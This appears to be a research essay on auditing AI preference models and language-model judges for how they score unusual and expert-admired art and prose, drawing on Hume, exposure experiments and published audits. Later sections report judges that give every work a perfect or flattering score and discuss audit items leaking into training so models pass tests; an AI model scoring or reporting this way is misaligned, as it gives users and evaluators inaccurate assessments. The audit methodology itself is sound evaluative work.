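David Hume made the classic case for trusting experts in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He accepted that beauty depends on people's feelings but thought some people's feelings are a better guide than others'. He described good critics as people who have sound sense and practice, notice fine detail, have compared many works and are free of prejudice, and he took their joint verdict to be the standard of taste.

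Judging works by whether good critics like them may sound circular, if good critics are just the people who like good works. Hume answers with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. People can check whether a critic notices what is there without first agreeing on what is good.

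The judges of the obfuscated code contest do well by Hume's criteria because they have long practice, judge blind and can check a claim about a program by running it. Curators usually know the artist's name, which can mislead them. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius called *The Supper at Emmaus* Vermeer's masterpiece, but the forger Han van Meegeren had painted it.

Hume also trusted works that people still admire after envy and fashion have faded. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. By Bayes' rule, each generation's admiration is further evidence of a work's value, but that evidence is weaker if later generations admire Homer mainly because their teachers did.

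Even Hume did not expect good critics to agree on everything. A reader might like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no way to settle such differences. On this account, experts can separate good work from bad without being able to rank all good works in a single order for everyone.

### Does familiarity keep paintings famous?

Psychologists have found that people often come to like something more just by seeing it repeatedly, which they call the mere exposure effect. If this effect explains why people admire famous paintings, the paintings' survival is weaker evidence of their quality.

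To test this, Cutting paired each of 66 works from Caillebotte's collection with another work by the same artist, similar in date, style and subject. Cutting and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and counted 4,232 appearances of these 132 pictures in 980 books. Cutting used each picture's count as a proxy for how often people were likely to have seen it. Viewers looked at each pair for several seconds and chose the picture they liked more.

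| Viewers | Number of viewers | Pairs | Chose the more often reproduced picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 166 | 66 | 59% |
| Academic staff and graduate students | 19 | 25 | 57% |
| Children aged 6 to 9 | 63 | 24 | 51% |
| Students, a year later | 112 | 25 | 58% |
| Students after extra exposure in class | 116 | 51 | 48% |

The first group of students preferred the pictures that had been reproduced more often, even though they said they recognised fewer than 3 percent of the images. The children had no such preference. Cutting attributes this to their having seen little Impressionist art.

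Alternatively, books may reproduce the better pictures more often, and adults may be able to see the difference. Cutting therefore reversed the exposure for the last group in the table. Over 21 classes, these students saw the less often reproduced picture in each pair four times and the other once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. They then chose the more often reproduced picture 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the same pairs in the first group. The quality of the pictures had not changed, so the extra exposure probably caused the shift.

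The experiment is good evidence that exposure affects liking, but quality may still matter a great deal. It compares Renoirs only with other Renoirs, not with pictures from cheap calendars. The shift from 57 to 48 percent is about 0.36 points in Bradley–Terry terms, enough to reverse a close choice but not a clear one. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* also cites a meta-analysis in which the exposure effect was somewhat weaker for paintings and line drawings.

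The children's choices fit Hume's theory as well as Cutting's, since children lack practice in looking at art. Hume's theory has more trouble explaining why students who had taken an art history course chose the more often reproduced picture 59 percent of the time, exactly as often as students who hadn't. If those pictures were better, training should have strengthened the preference, though a course or two is not much practice.

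### Did the French state pick the best pictures?

The Caillebotte collection allows a more direct test of expert selection, because the French state accepted 38 of its works and rejected the rest. In Cutting's first experiment, students chose the Caillebotte works now in the Orsay over the works paired with them 53 percent of the time, a lead that was not statistically significant. They chose the collection's other works only 42 percent of the time.

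The works in the Orsay appeared in Cornell's books 49.7 times on average, and the others 9.6 times. When Cutting adjusted for this, being in the Orsay made no detectable difference to students' choices, so those choices don't show that the officials chose well. Cutting concludes that what matters is how often a picture appears, and that museums help by making it available and promoting it.

The adjustment could also hide real differences in quality. If the officials took the better pictures, and authors reproduced them because they were better, adjusting for reproduction removes part of the effect of quality along with the effect of publicity, and the data can't be used to separate the two.

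Cutting assumes that works in the canon deserve their place, and that many works outside it are equally worthy. An auditor who accepts this can use famous works as examples of good art but can't assume that less famous ones are worse.

### Seeing more of a bad painting

If exposure alone determined taste, people should also come to like bad paintings. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) tested this with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work critics have called kitsch. For comparison, it used little-known paintings with roughly similar subjects and colours by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist.

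A press release, *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), reports that 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes. They then viewed all 60 images in succession and rated how much they liked each on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen Kinkade's work, the less they liked it. Their ratings of Millais did not change significantly, although the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* reports that liking for Millais rose.

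Meskin compares Kinkade's paintings to badly made beer, whose faults may not be obvious from the first sip. On this explanation, repeated viewing helps people notice garish colours and stale imagery, much as practice improves Hume's critics. That would matter for preference models because their raters may choose in seconds, as HPSv3's did. A model trained on such choices could predict first impressions well without predicting what the same people would think after seven weeks.

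The evidence for this explanation is limited. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting replies that one painter can't represent all bad art. A proper test would need at least two bad artists and two good ones, all from the same period, but Millais died in 1896 and Kinkade was born in 1958. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* notes that more participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade. Students may have tired of Kinkade's style, which wouldn't prove that it was bad.

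Follow-up work also risks circularity. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) propose repeated exposure as a rough test of whether art is bad. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art but dropped the idea when they came to like his paintings more. If researchers exclude every supposedly bad painter whose work improves with familiarity, they guarantee the finding that people like bad art less as they see more of it. The original experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose Kinkade largely for critics' views of his work and their own.

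Both experiments measured quick reactions. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, contrasts these with how the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours with a painting before judging it. Nanay also points out that both experiments tested people on pictures they had already seen. Even if people like one Sisley more after seeing it many times, they may not like other Sisleys more, so the results can't explain a taste for a whole style.

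Evaluating art may affect what people like more than seeing it often does. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like challenging portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after only becoming familiar with them. Critics also evaluate works, so this result gives some support to Hume's emphasis on practice.

### Taste as a marker of class

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu explained expert taste differently. In *Distinction* (1979), he analysed surveys of about 1,200 people in France and found that taste in music, photography and much else followed education and social class. More educated people were more willing to say that an ordinary subject, such as cabbages or tree bark, could make a beautiful photograph. Bourdieu argued that the ability to admire form apart from subject comes from upbringing and schooling, and that it sets people who have it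 apart from those who don't.

On this view, a museum's collection reflects the taste of a powerful group. A model that scores abstract paintings below pictures of sunsets would then match the preferences of people with less education, and an auditor who called this an error would be favoring one class's taste over another's.

Bourdieu's findings don't settle whether educated taste has value beyond marking status. Schooling can give people status and also teach them to notice things. Musical training is unevenly distributed too, but trained listeners do hear when a chord is out of tune. Cases are harder to judge when experts agree on a preference but can't point to anything others could learn to notice. Agreement among people with similar training, such as the MFA writers, can't by itself show whether a preference rests on something others could learn to notice.

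An auditor should look for experts with varied backgrounds. If curators in several countries, self-taught artists and working-class critics all admire a painting, class is less likely to explain their agreement.

### When the experts said no

Some experts also opposed Caillebotte's gift. Jean-Léon Gérôme, an influential painter in the official Paris art world, reportedly called the paintings "filth" and said that accepting them would be "a blot on morality", though versions of the quotation vary. The state also had trouble finding room for the collection. Cézanne's *Bathers at Rest*, which it did not take, is now in the Barnes Foundation in Philadelphia.

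Gérôme was a trained and experienced painter who rejected Impressionism, so a claim that experts value a work should specify when they did. A model that gives an Impressionist painting a low score may be reproducing a judgment that many experts once shared, perhaps for a similar reason. Loose brushwork looked unfinished to many viewers in the 1870s, and a model that has learned to penalise smeared textures might penalise it too. A preference model trained on the choices of Parisians at the time would probably have steered painters away from Impressionism.

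The later verdict may deserve more trust, because later critics could compare Impressionism with the art that followed it and were not competing with the painters for sales and honours. But they had grown up with Monet on posters and calendars, so Cutting's exposure effect may have influenced them.

Early rejection is not a sign of greatness either. People remember the rejected painters who later became famous and forget the many who stayed obscure. An auditor could still use this history by choosing works that experts admire now and pairing those that critics first rejected with works of the same date and subject that critics admired from the start. If a model consistently scored the first group lower, its scores would resemble the early critics' judgments.

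### Should a model share human taste?

Even if the experts are right about the works, a low score is not necessarily an error, because a preference model predicts preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. If that challenge is right, a model could predict every lay choice correctly and still give valuable works low scores.

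*Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (Helliwell, 2024) argues that value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, covers aesthetic values as well as the moral ones it usually concerns. Helliwell uses examples from computer vision to suggest that AI may already be misaligned with human values in art. Although this may be a concern for AI creativity, Helliwell concludes that we should not want full alignment in aesthetics. The AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *#14 Alice Helliwell* presents this as the idea that future AI might create aesthetic value by challenging human tastes instead of copying them.

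If Helliwell is right, matching curators' taste can't be the goal either. A system that had learned the taste of every curator in 1870 might never have produced a painting like Monet's. But the argument also counts against a preference model that pushes generators towards average taste, and Guo and colleagues cite it in arguing against a single aesthetic standard.

The best reply is that people want surprising art because they value originality, which is itself a human aesthetic value. On this view, an AI system that departs from current taste in a worthwhile way is still aligned with human values at a more general level. Helliwell could answer that some AI art might have value that nobody yet recognises. That is possible, but until people recognised that value, they could not tell the art from a failure. Impressionism counts as a success because people eventually came to value it, so the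 success of even a radical departure depends on human judgement.

The reply also depends on whether the system is an image generator or a preference model. An image generator can depart from human taste by making something new. A preference model only scores work, and if it scores unfamiliar work low, it makes the generator less likely to experiment. Helliwell's argument therefore gives no reason to welcome low scores for experimental work.

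### A weaker premise

The audit needs to assume only that users may reasonably want the model to respect experts' judgement, whether or not the experts are right. A magazine editor looking for experimental fiction or a student who asks for a Cubist portrait wants a system that can tell a good example from a poor one by the standards of people who know the field. Neither has to prove that such work is better than a bestseller or a stock photograph.

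This premise holds despite most of the objections. If repeated exposure or a privileged upbringing gave someone a taste for Cézanne, they still have it and may reasonably want a picture that satisfies it. The objections do affect which experts deserve this respect. Their judgement should concern the work itself, and they should be able to give reasons that an interested user could examine. A collector who chose works for their rarity, or a jury that gave a prize to its friends, would not qualify.

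The weaker premise also limits what the auditor can demand. As with obfuscated code, the model should give a good Cubist picture of a harbour a high score when the user has asked for one, or when other evidence suggests the user would want it. Experts' admiration for Cubism doesn't override a plain request for "a nice picture of a harbour".

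## What a low score can and cannot show

Users may reasonably want a model to respect experts' judgement, but a low score for an admired work doesn't show why the model gave it. The table compares the main audits by the features that help to identify the cause. Guo and colleagues ran the three tests of HPSv3, Taylor and colleagues tested LAION's predictor, and Singh and colleagues tested CLIP. Gururangan and colleagues tested the quality filter, *Beyond Correctness* tested the four preference models for prose, and Haverals and Martin used Queneau's exercises.

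| Scoring model | Collection | Comparison set | Same prompt for both? | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | About 10,000 LAPIS paintings | Published averages of AI generators | No | Shuffled captions, scored only by BLIP | Paintings averaged 5.86; nine of eleven generators averaged over 8 |
| HPSv3 | 2,928 deliberately rough contest photographs | Clean AI pictures of the same content | Yes | Some rough pictures also AI-made | Clean pictures led by 5.90 points |
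| HPSv3 | Rough AI pictures | Ordinary AI pictures | Yes | Matching models without preference training | Better-fitting picture scored higher in 38.1% of pairs |
| LAION predictor | The Met and WikiArt | Other works in the same collections | No prompt | Results split by department, genre and artist | No abstract painting reached 6 |
| CLIP with "masterpiece" captions | Works by women in the Met | Works by men in the Met | Yes | Medium, century, image shape | No significant difference |
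| GPT-3-style quality filter | Pulitzer-winning books | Self-published novels and other genres | No prompt | None for genre or length | Winning poetry and drama scored below self-published novels |
| Four preference models | AI texts that trained annotators favoured | AI texts that they rejected | Yes | Serious errors removed | Right in 52.7% of pairs |
| Thirteen language-model judges | 30 of Queneau's exercises | GPT-4's versions | Yes | No labels, true labels, swapped labels | Chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels |

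No row in the table combines a preference model, works that experts chose for their merit, and the same prompt for both works in a pair. HPSv3 was tested with a fixed prompt only on contest photographs and generated pictures, and the tests on Pulitzer winners and Queneau used other kinds of model. Only Haverals and Martin had lay people judge the same pairs as the models. Obfuscated code has no row because nobody appears to have published scores for it.

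### Six explanations of a low score

A preference model may give an experimental story a low score because it correctly predicts majority taste. If so, lay raters who compare that story with another under the same prompt should also prefer the other one, by about the margin the scores imply. The closest evidence comes from Queneau's exercises, where the models' choices correlated with people's at about 0.8. But those models were language-model judges, and nobody has made the same comparison for HPSv3 and paintings.

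Lay raters' choices also depend on the question they are asked. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) paired ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition with ten that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from recognised the machine-written ones as kitschy, even when they liked them better. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that an auditor should ask raters separately which work they like and which they think is better. If raters like the low-scoring story less but consider it better, the model has predicted only which one they like.

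A low score may also mean that the training data contained too few works of that kind. If so, adding more of them, judged by the same sort of raters, should improve the model's predictions. *LitBench* reports a roughly similar result. A preference model reached 78 percent accuracy on forum stories after training on many pairs of them. But the new data also reflected the forum voters' taste, so familiarity with the stories may not fully explain the result.

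An easier check is to train the same model several times from different random starting points. The copies should give similar scores where the training data determines the answer, and their scores will often vary where it doesn't. If the scores varied for Cubist paintings but not for sunsets, missing data would be a likely cause of the low scores for Cubist paintings. Similar scores would prove less, because all the copies could share a mistake.

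If a model can't make sense of a work, damaging the work should barely change its score. Moëll tested this on a language-model judge, DeepSeek R1, using five well-known passages. Simplifying their structure lowered the ratings by an average of 2.8 points out of 10, and combining several kinds of damage lowered them by 5.6. The judge was therefore responding to something in the prose, though the ratings may have fallen partly because the damage made the famous passages harder to recognise.

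For images, the edited faces are the best evidence. In a test by Guo and colleagues, HPSv3 usually scored the happy face higher when the prompt asked for sadness, fear or anger. The older preference model HPSv2 favoured the matching face in 88 percent of cases for sadness, 64 percent for fear and 70 percent for anger. A preference model can evidently do this task, so a failure to understand it is unlikely to explain HPSv3's result.

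If a photograph reproduced an object poorly, its score would differ greatly from the scores of other photographs of the same object. Xu tested brightness and found only small differences, and nobody appears to have tested backdrop or framing.

A score gap caused by mismatched prompts should disappear when both works share a prompt. The gap for rough photographs was 5.90 points even under a shared caption, so mismatched prompts don't explain it, but they could still explain the gap for the LAPIS paintings. The choice of scale can also mislead. On LAION's predictor, Picasso's works score far below Cortès's street scenes but above most web images.

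Lastly, experts may have kept the works for reasons other than quality. If so, low scores should cluster among works whose acquisition records mention rarity or historical interest. None of the audits sorted works this way. The Met's Greek and Roman department would be a good place to start, since it has the lowest median score of any department.

An auditor can check prompts, photographs and acquisition records without recruiting anyone, so it makes sense to do that first. Recruiting lay raters is worth the cost if a gap remains after those checks.

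### Unusual work that experts consider bad

After all these checks, the auditor still won't know whether the model can distinguish good unusual work from bad. A model might score *The Scream* low because it scores every distorted face low, or because it can't distinguish Munch's distortions from a beginner's. To find out which explanation is right, the auditor also needs to score unusual work that experts consider bad, which most audits don't include.

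The Museum of Bad Art, in the Boston area, collects sincere paintings that went wrong, such as *Lucy in the Field with Flowers*. The Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which ran from 1982 to 2024, asked for "an atrocious opening sentence to the worst novel ever written". *Dark & Stormy* (Govindarajan and Biester, 2025) compared 1,778 of the entries that the organisers had selected for display with 7,901 opening sentences from novels.

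The contest sentences are longer than the novel openings, averaging 70.5 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 24.5, and contain more pairs of adjective and noun, 2.7 on average compared with 0.77. Some of those pairs, such as "indigent zucchini", hardly ever occur in ordinary web text. A humour detector trained on standard jokes scored the contest sentences about as low as the novel openings, so it failed to detect a kind of joke that wasn't in its training data.

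An auditor would have to compare texts of similar length, because a preference model might score a 70-token sentence differently because of its length, whatever its quality. The auditor would also need to sort the novel openings, since the list includes sentences by amateurs as well as by Austen and Dickens.

A harder problem is that the contest's winners are skillfully written to be bad. If the request is for a serious first sentence, they should lose to almost any competent opening, but if it is for a comically awful one, they should win. The auditor should use both requests. Paintings from the Museum of Bad Art don't have this ambiguity if the painters were sincere, but the museum's curators choose failures that are fun to look at, so typical failures may be duller.

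### The double comparison

With bad works in hand, the auditor can compare two gaps. One is the gap between admired and bad unusual work, and the other is the gap between admired and bad ordinary work:

double comparison = (admired unusual − bad unusual) − (admired ordinary − bad ordinary)

Each term is an average score. The works within each pair of brackets should share a prompt, so that any prompt offset cancels.

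For paintings, the ordinary half could use the artists from the exposure experiment by Meskin and colleagues, with Millais for the admired works and Kinkade for the bad ones. For code, a program scrambled by software can stand in for bad unusual work.

The scores below are invented.

| Invented model | Admired unusual | Bad unusual | Unusual gap | Admired ordinary | Bad ordinary | Ordinary gap | Double comparison |
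|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores, good ranking | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Low scores, no ranking | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Low scores, reversed ranking | 3 | 5 | −2 | 9 | 6 | 3 | −5 |
| High scores, no ranking | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | −3 |

Three of these models score admired unusual work six points below admired ordinary work. An audit that left out the bad works would give all three the same result, but they would behave very differently in use.

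The model with low scores and a good ranking rates all unusual work six points below ordinary work of similar standing, but it ranks unusual works against each other as well as it ranks ordinary ones. If a magazine editor asked for experimental stories and the system generated ten, this model could pick out the best. It would do harm only where unusual and ordinary outputs compete, as when a user asks for "a story" without specifying a style. A developer could correct much of that harm by adding a constant to the scores of unusual work.

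Adding a constant to its scores would not help the model that can't rank unusual work, because its scores for that work contain no information about quality. The model that ranks this work in reverse is worse, because a generator trained on it would learn to make bad experimental art. But that model does distinguish good work from bad, and retraining might correct the ranking.

The auditor should always report both gaps along with the result, because a model that can't rank anything has two gaps of zero, so its double comparison is also zero.

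The result also depends on how bad the bad works are. If the bad unusual paintings are much worse than the bad ordinary ones, the gap between the model's scores for good and bad unusual paintings will make it look better at judging unusual art than it is. The same experts should therefore rate all four groups, so that the auditor can choose works with a similar difference in quality between good and bad in both categories.

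Sample size matters more here than in a simple comparison because all four averages contain noise. If each group has n works and its scores have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the double comparison is 2s/√n. With a standard deviation of 3 points and 100 works per group, the margin of error is about ±1.2 points, small enough to detect a result of −3. With 25 works per group, the margin grows to about ±2.4 points, and the same result would be barely detectable.

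### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have scored all four groups with a preference model. The best precedent is a 2011 study of people by the psychologists Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner. They paired each of 30 abstract paintings by famous artists with a superficially similar one by a child or an animal. They told HuffPost (2011) that they asked people which painting they preferred and which was the better work of art. They also varied the labels to see whether people were just following the artist's name.

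*You Can't Ape It* (Behavioral Scientist) reports that people without art training rated professional artists' work more highly than work by children and animals. Winner's *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* (The Wall Street Journal, 2018) describes a follow-up in which participants saw the same images one at a time and rated them on several qualities, without being told that any were by children or animals. The artists' works scored higher on only two qualities, including how intentional they looked.

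The size of the advantage is disputed. *Abstract art grandmasters score like class D amateurs* (2011), a sceptical reply, likens the painters to weak chess players. Chess ratings use essentially the same formula as Bradley–Terry scores. Under that formula, a painter who won two-thirds of the pairs would lead by only about 0.7 points. A modest lead still shows that people can tell the two groups apart, but not that they see a great difference in quality.

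Preschool children gave a reversed ranking in a study by Jenny Nissel and colleagues, described in The Psychologist. They consistently preferred paintings by children and animals to those by artists, and also thought them better. The preschoolers could evidently tell the two groups of paintings apart, since otherwise they would have chosen each about equally often.

An auditor could run the same 30 pairs through HPSv3 under a single caption, such as "an abstract painting". If the model scored the artist's work higher in 21 or more pairs, or in nine or fewer, chance would be an unlikely explanation. This would test only the unusual half of the double comparison. Also, a child's painting isn't quite the same as one that experts have judged bad.

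The nearest test for prose used nonsense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports an experiment by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, who asked OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate sentences for literary quality. Heilig started with a plain description of a man in the rain who sees a surveillance camera, then added film noir atmosphere, bodily references and technical jargon until it made little sense. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on. One highly rated sentence contains the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

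Heilig's result is evidence that some language-model judges reward prose for sounding literary. It doesn't show whether they would rank the nonsense above admired experimental writing, because Heilig started from plain text. Adding passages from *Finnegans Wake* with equally strange vocabulary would test that.

The image dataset in *ArtiMuse* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) could supply all four groups. Professionals with between three and more than 30 years' experience scored its 10,000 images, which include paintings, calligraphy, photographs and AI pictures. The paper lists 12 earlier datasets, 11 of which relied on non-experts. An auditor could sort the paintings into unusual and ordinary, then take the highest- and lowest-scored works of each kind. Many of the images come from student assignments and competitions, so models are less likely to recognise them than a Picasso.

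### Why a high score does not clear a model

The invented model that gives high scores without ranking the works would pass an audit of admired works alone. Some real judges behave much like it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories on 11 dimensions without knowing who wrote them. The model gave every machine-written story a perfect score on several dimensions, including originality and overall creativity, so those scores can't help anyone choose between these stories. People's ratings were very different.

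Cao and colleagues found a similar problem with images. General models that accept both pictures and text tended to praise images regardless of their quality. Such a model would probably praise both a Cubist masterpiece and a failed imitation of one.

A model can also give a work a high score because it recognises the work or its author's name. Or it may score a whole medium highly, as LAION's predictor seems to do with oil paintings, without distinguishing good examples from bad ones. Comparing the scores of good and bad work of the same kind helps address both problems.

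### When the test becomes training data

A developer who learns that a model scores Cubism low might add the audited paintings to its training data with high scores. The next audit would find high scores, but the paintings would no longer work as a test, because the model might have memorised them or learned to score anything with broken outlines highly.

Some models may already recognise phrases from Heilig's experiment. After publishing a similar test in August 2025, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of the phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognise them. Newer models could also have picked them up from articles about the test. Either way, good behaviour on those phrases no longer shows how a model would treat new nonsense.

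Training on other unusual works is reasonable and may be the best way to fix the problem, as long as the test works stay separate. Auditors should divide a collection by artist, because a model trained on half of Picasso's paintings has an advantage on the other half. They could also publish the method and some examples while keeping most of the works private. Keeping them private is easier with open models, which an auditor can run locally, because scoring a work through a company's service means sending it to that company.

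The obfuscated code contest produces new winners each year that older models can't have seen. The Bulwer-Lytton contest, however, has ended, and its entries are on a public website, so models may have already seen them.

### What developers could do with a finding

The easiest response is to report results by type of work. Taylor and colleagues published LAION's scores for each genre, style and artist in WikiArt, and urge developers to replace universal measures of aesthetics with more descriptive and pluralistic evaluation. If HPSv3's accuracy were reported separately for abstract pictures, dark pictures and deliberately blurred pictures, a developer could see where not to rely on it.

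Developers could also give the user's explicit request more weight than general appeal, for example by adding to the preference score a weight w times the probability that the picture matches the request. If a blurred picture matches with probability 0.9 and a clean one with probability 0.2, the blurred picture's bonus is 0.7w larger. w has to be more than 8.4 to overcome the average gap of 5.90 points, and almost 19 for photographs with analog degradation, where the gap was 13.2.

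A single weight is therefore hard to choose. It may be better to discard the pictures that don't meet the request, then rank the rest by appeal. But ranking by appeal would tend to select the least blurred picture that still meets the request.

Guo and colleagues' results give some support to rewarding image generators for following prompts. They tested versions of the image generator Flux on captions specifying rough effects, using BLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the captions. PrefFlux, which was trained to follow complex prompts, averaged 0.917. The original Flux Dev averaged 0.893, and DanceFlux, trained partly for general appeal, averaged 0.813. PrefFlux's pictures also showed sadness, fear and anger about as clearly as Flux Dev's, or more clearly. Guo and colleagues consider the benefit of PrefFlux's training slight, but it avoided the damage they found in DanceFlux.

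Users could also control the result directly. Guo and colleagues describe AttriCtrl, a system that lets people set attributes such as brightness and detail. It doesn't have to predict anyone's taste, but it covers only a few attributes and doesn't deal with intentional ugliness.

### Do personal preference models help?

A personalised preference model takes information about the user, such as an identifier or past choices, as well as the request and the output. It can therefore give the same experimental poem a high score for one reader and a low score for another.

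How much personalization helps depends on how much people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Nearly all the methods performed about the same on summaries of Reddit posts, where a majority vote already matched each person's choices 81 to 87 percent of the time. On a dataset built around opposing preferences, their performance differed by up to 36 percent.

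For personalisation to help, readers must also agree with their own earlier choices more often than with one another's. For the general readers of the AI and human passages, a model that gives each passage one score for all readers could be at most about 66 percent accurate. If a reader who saw the same pair again would repeat their choice 80 percent of the time, the same formula gives a limit of about 89 percent for a model of that reader alone.

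Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how often several kinds of model predicted the choices of people with unusual preferences and of everyone else. In the Personal-LLM dataset, they defined the minority as the 15 percent of users with the least common preferences. In the DSP dataset, the minority was three types of user who each made up 5 percent of the total. The table shows the results for each group.

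| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO, a personalised model | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF, a personalised model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
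| Further training on minority users only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

On DSP, the standard model did much worse than chance for the minority, because it usually predicted what the majority would choose. Personalisation alone didn't reliably fix this, as GPO's results show. PAFO first trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one model to reproduce each specialist's score gaps on that group's comparisons. It requires group labels only during training.

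Accuracy for majority users generally fell little, if at all. PAFO was almost exactly as accurate as the standard model for DSP's majority and 3.2 points more accurate for Personal-LLM's. Giving minority users extra weight lowered accuracy for DSP's majority by 2.4 points. Only the model trained further on minority users alone was much less accurate, doing no better than guessing for DSP's majority.

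When Dong and colleagues trained an existing preference model on individual users' choices, its performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 percent with the two datasets where users disagreed more. A developer would probably need a separate safety check that doesn't vary with taste. For new users, one method came close to the accuracy of fully trained individual models after 30 to 300 comparisons, though that is still a lot to ask of someone who only wants a poem.

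*One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a model trained only on a user's past feedback may overfit to it and amplify extremes. Someone who once chose three Cubist pictures might then see little else. Drawing partly on other users' preferences would reduce that risk.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) responds to the objection that average preferences already work well enough for hundreds of millions of people. It argues that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, and that overall satisfaction hides the people whom the average serves badly. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the gain from personalization would justify the expense. For a reader who wants conventional stories, that gain may be close to zero.

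The evidence is also weaker for unusual art. Personal-LLM simulates each user with a weighted average of the scores from eight existing preference models. If all eight score a plain story above an experimental one, every weighted average will too, so no simulated user can prefer the experimental story. The dataset may therefore leave out the people the audit is meant to protect.

A better experiment would recruit real readers of experimental fiction, train a personalised model on some of their choices and apply the double comparison to new works. The model might learn only that these readers like strange prose, and raise its scores for both *Finnegans Wake* and Heilig's nonsense.
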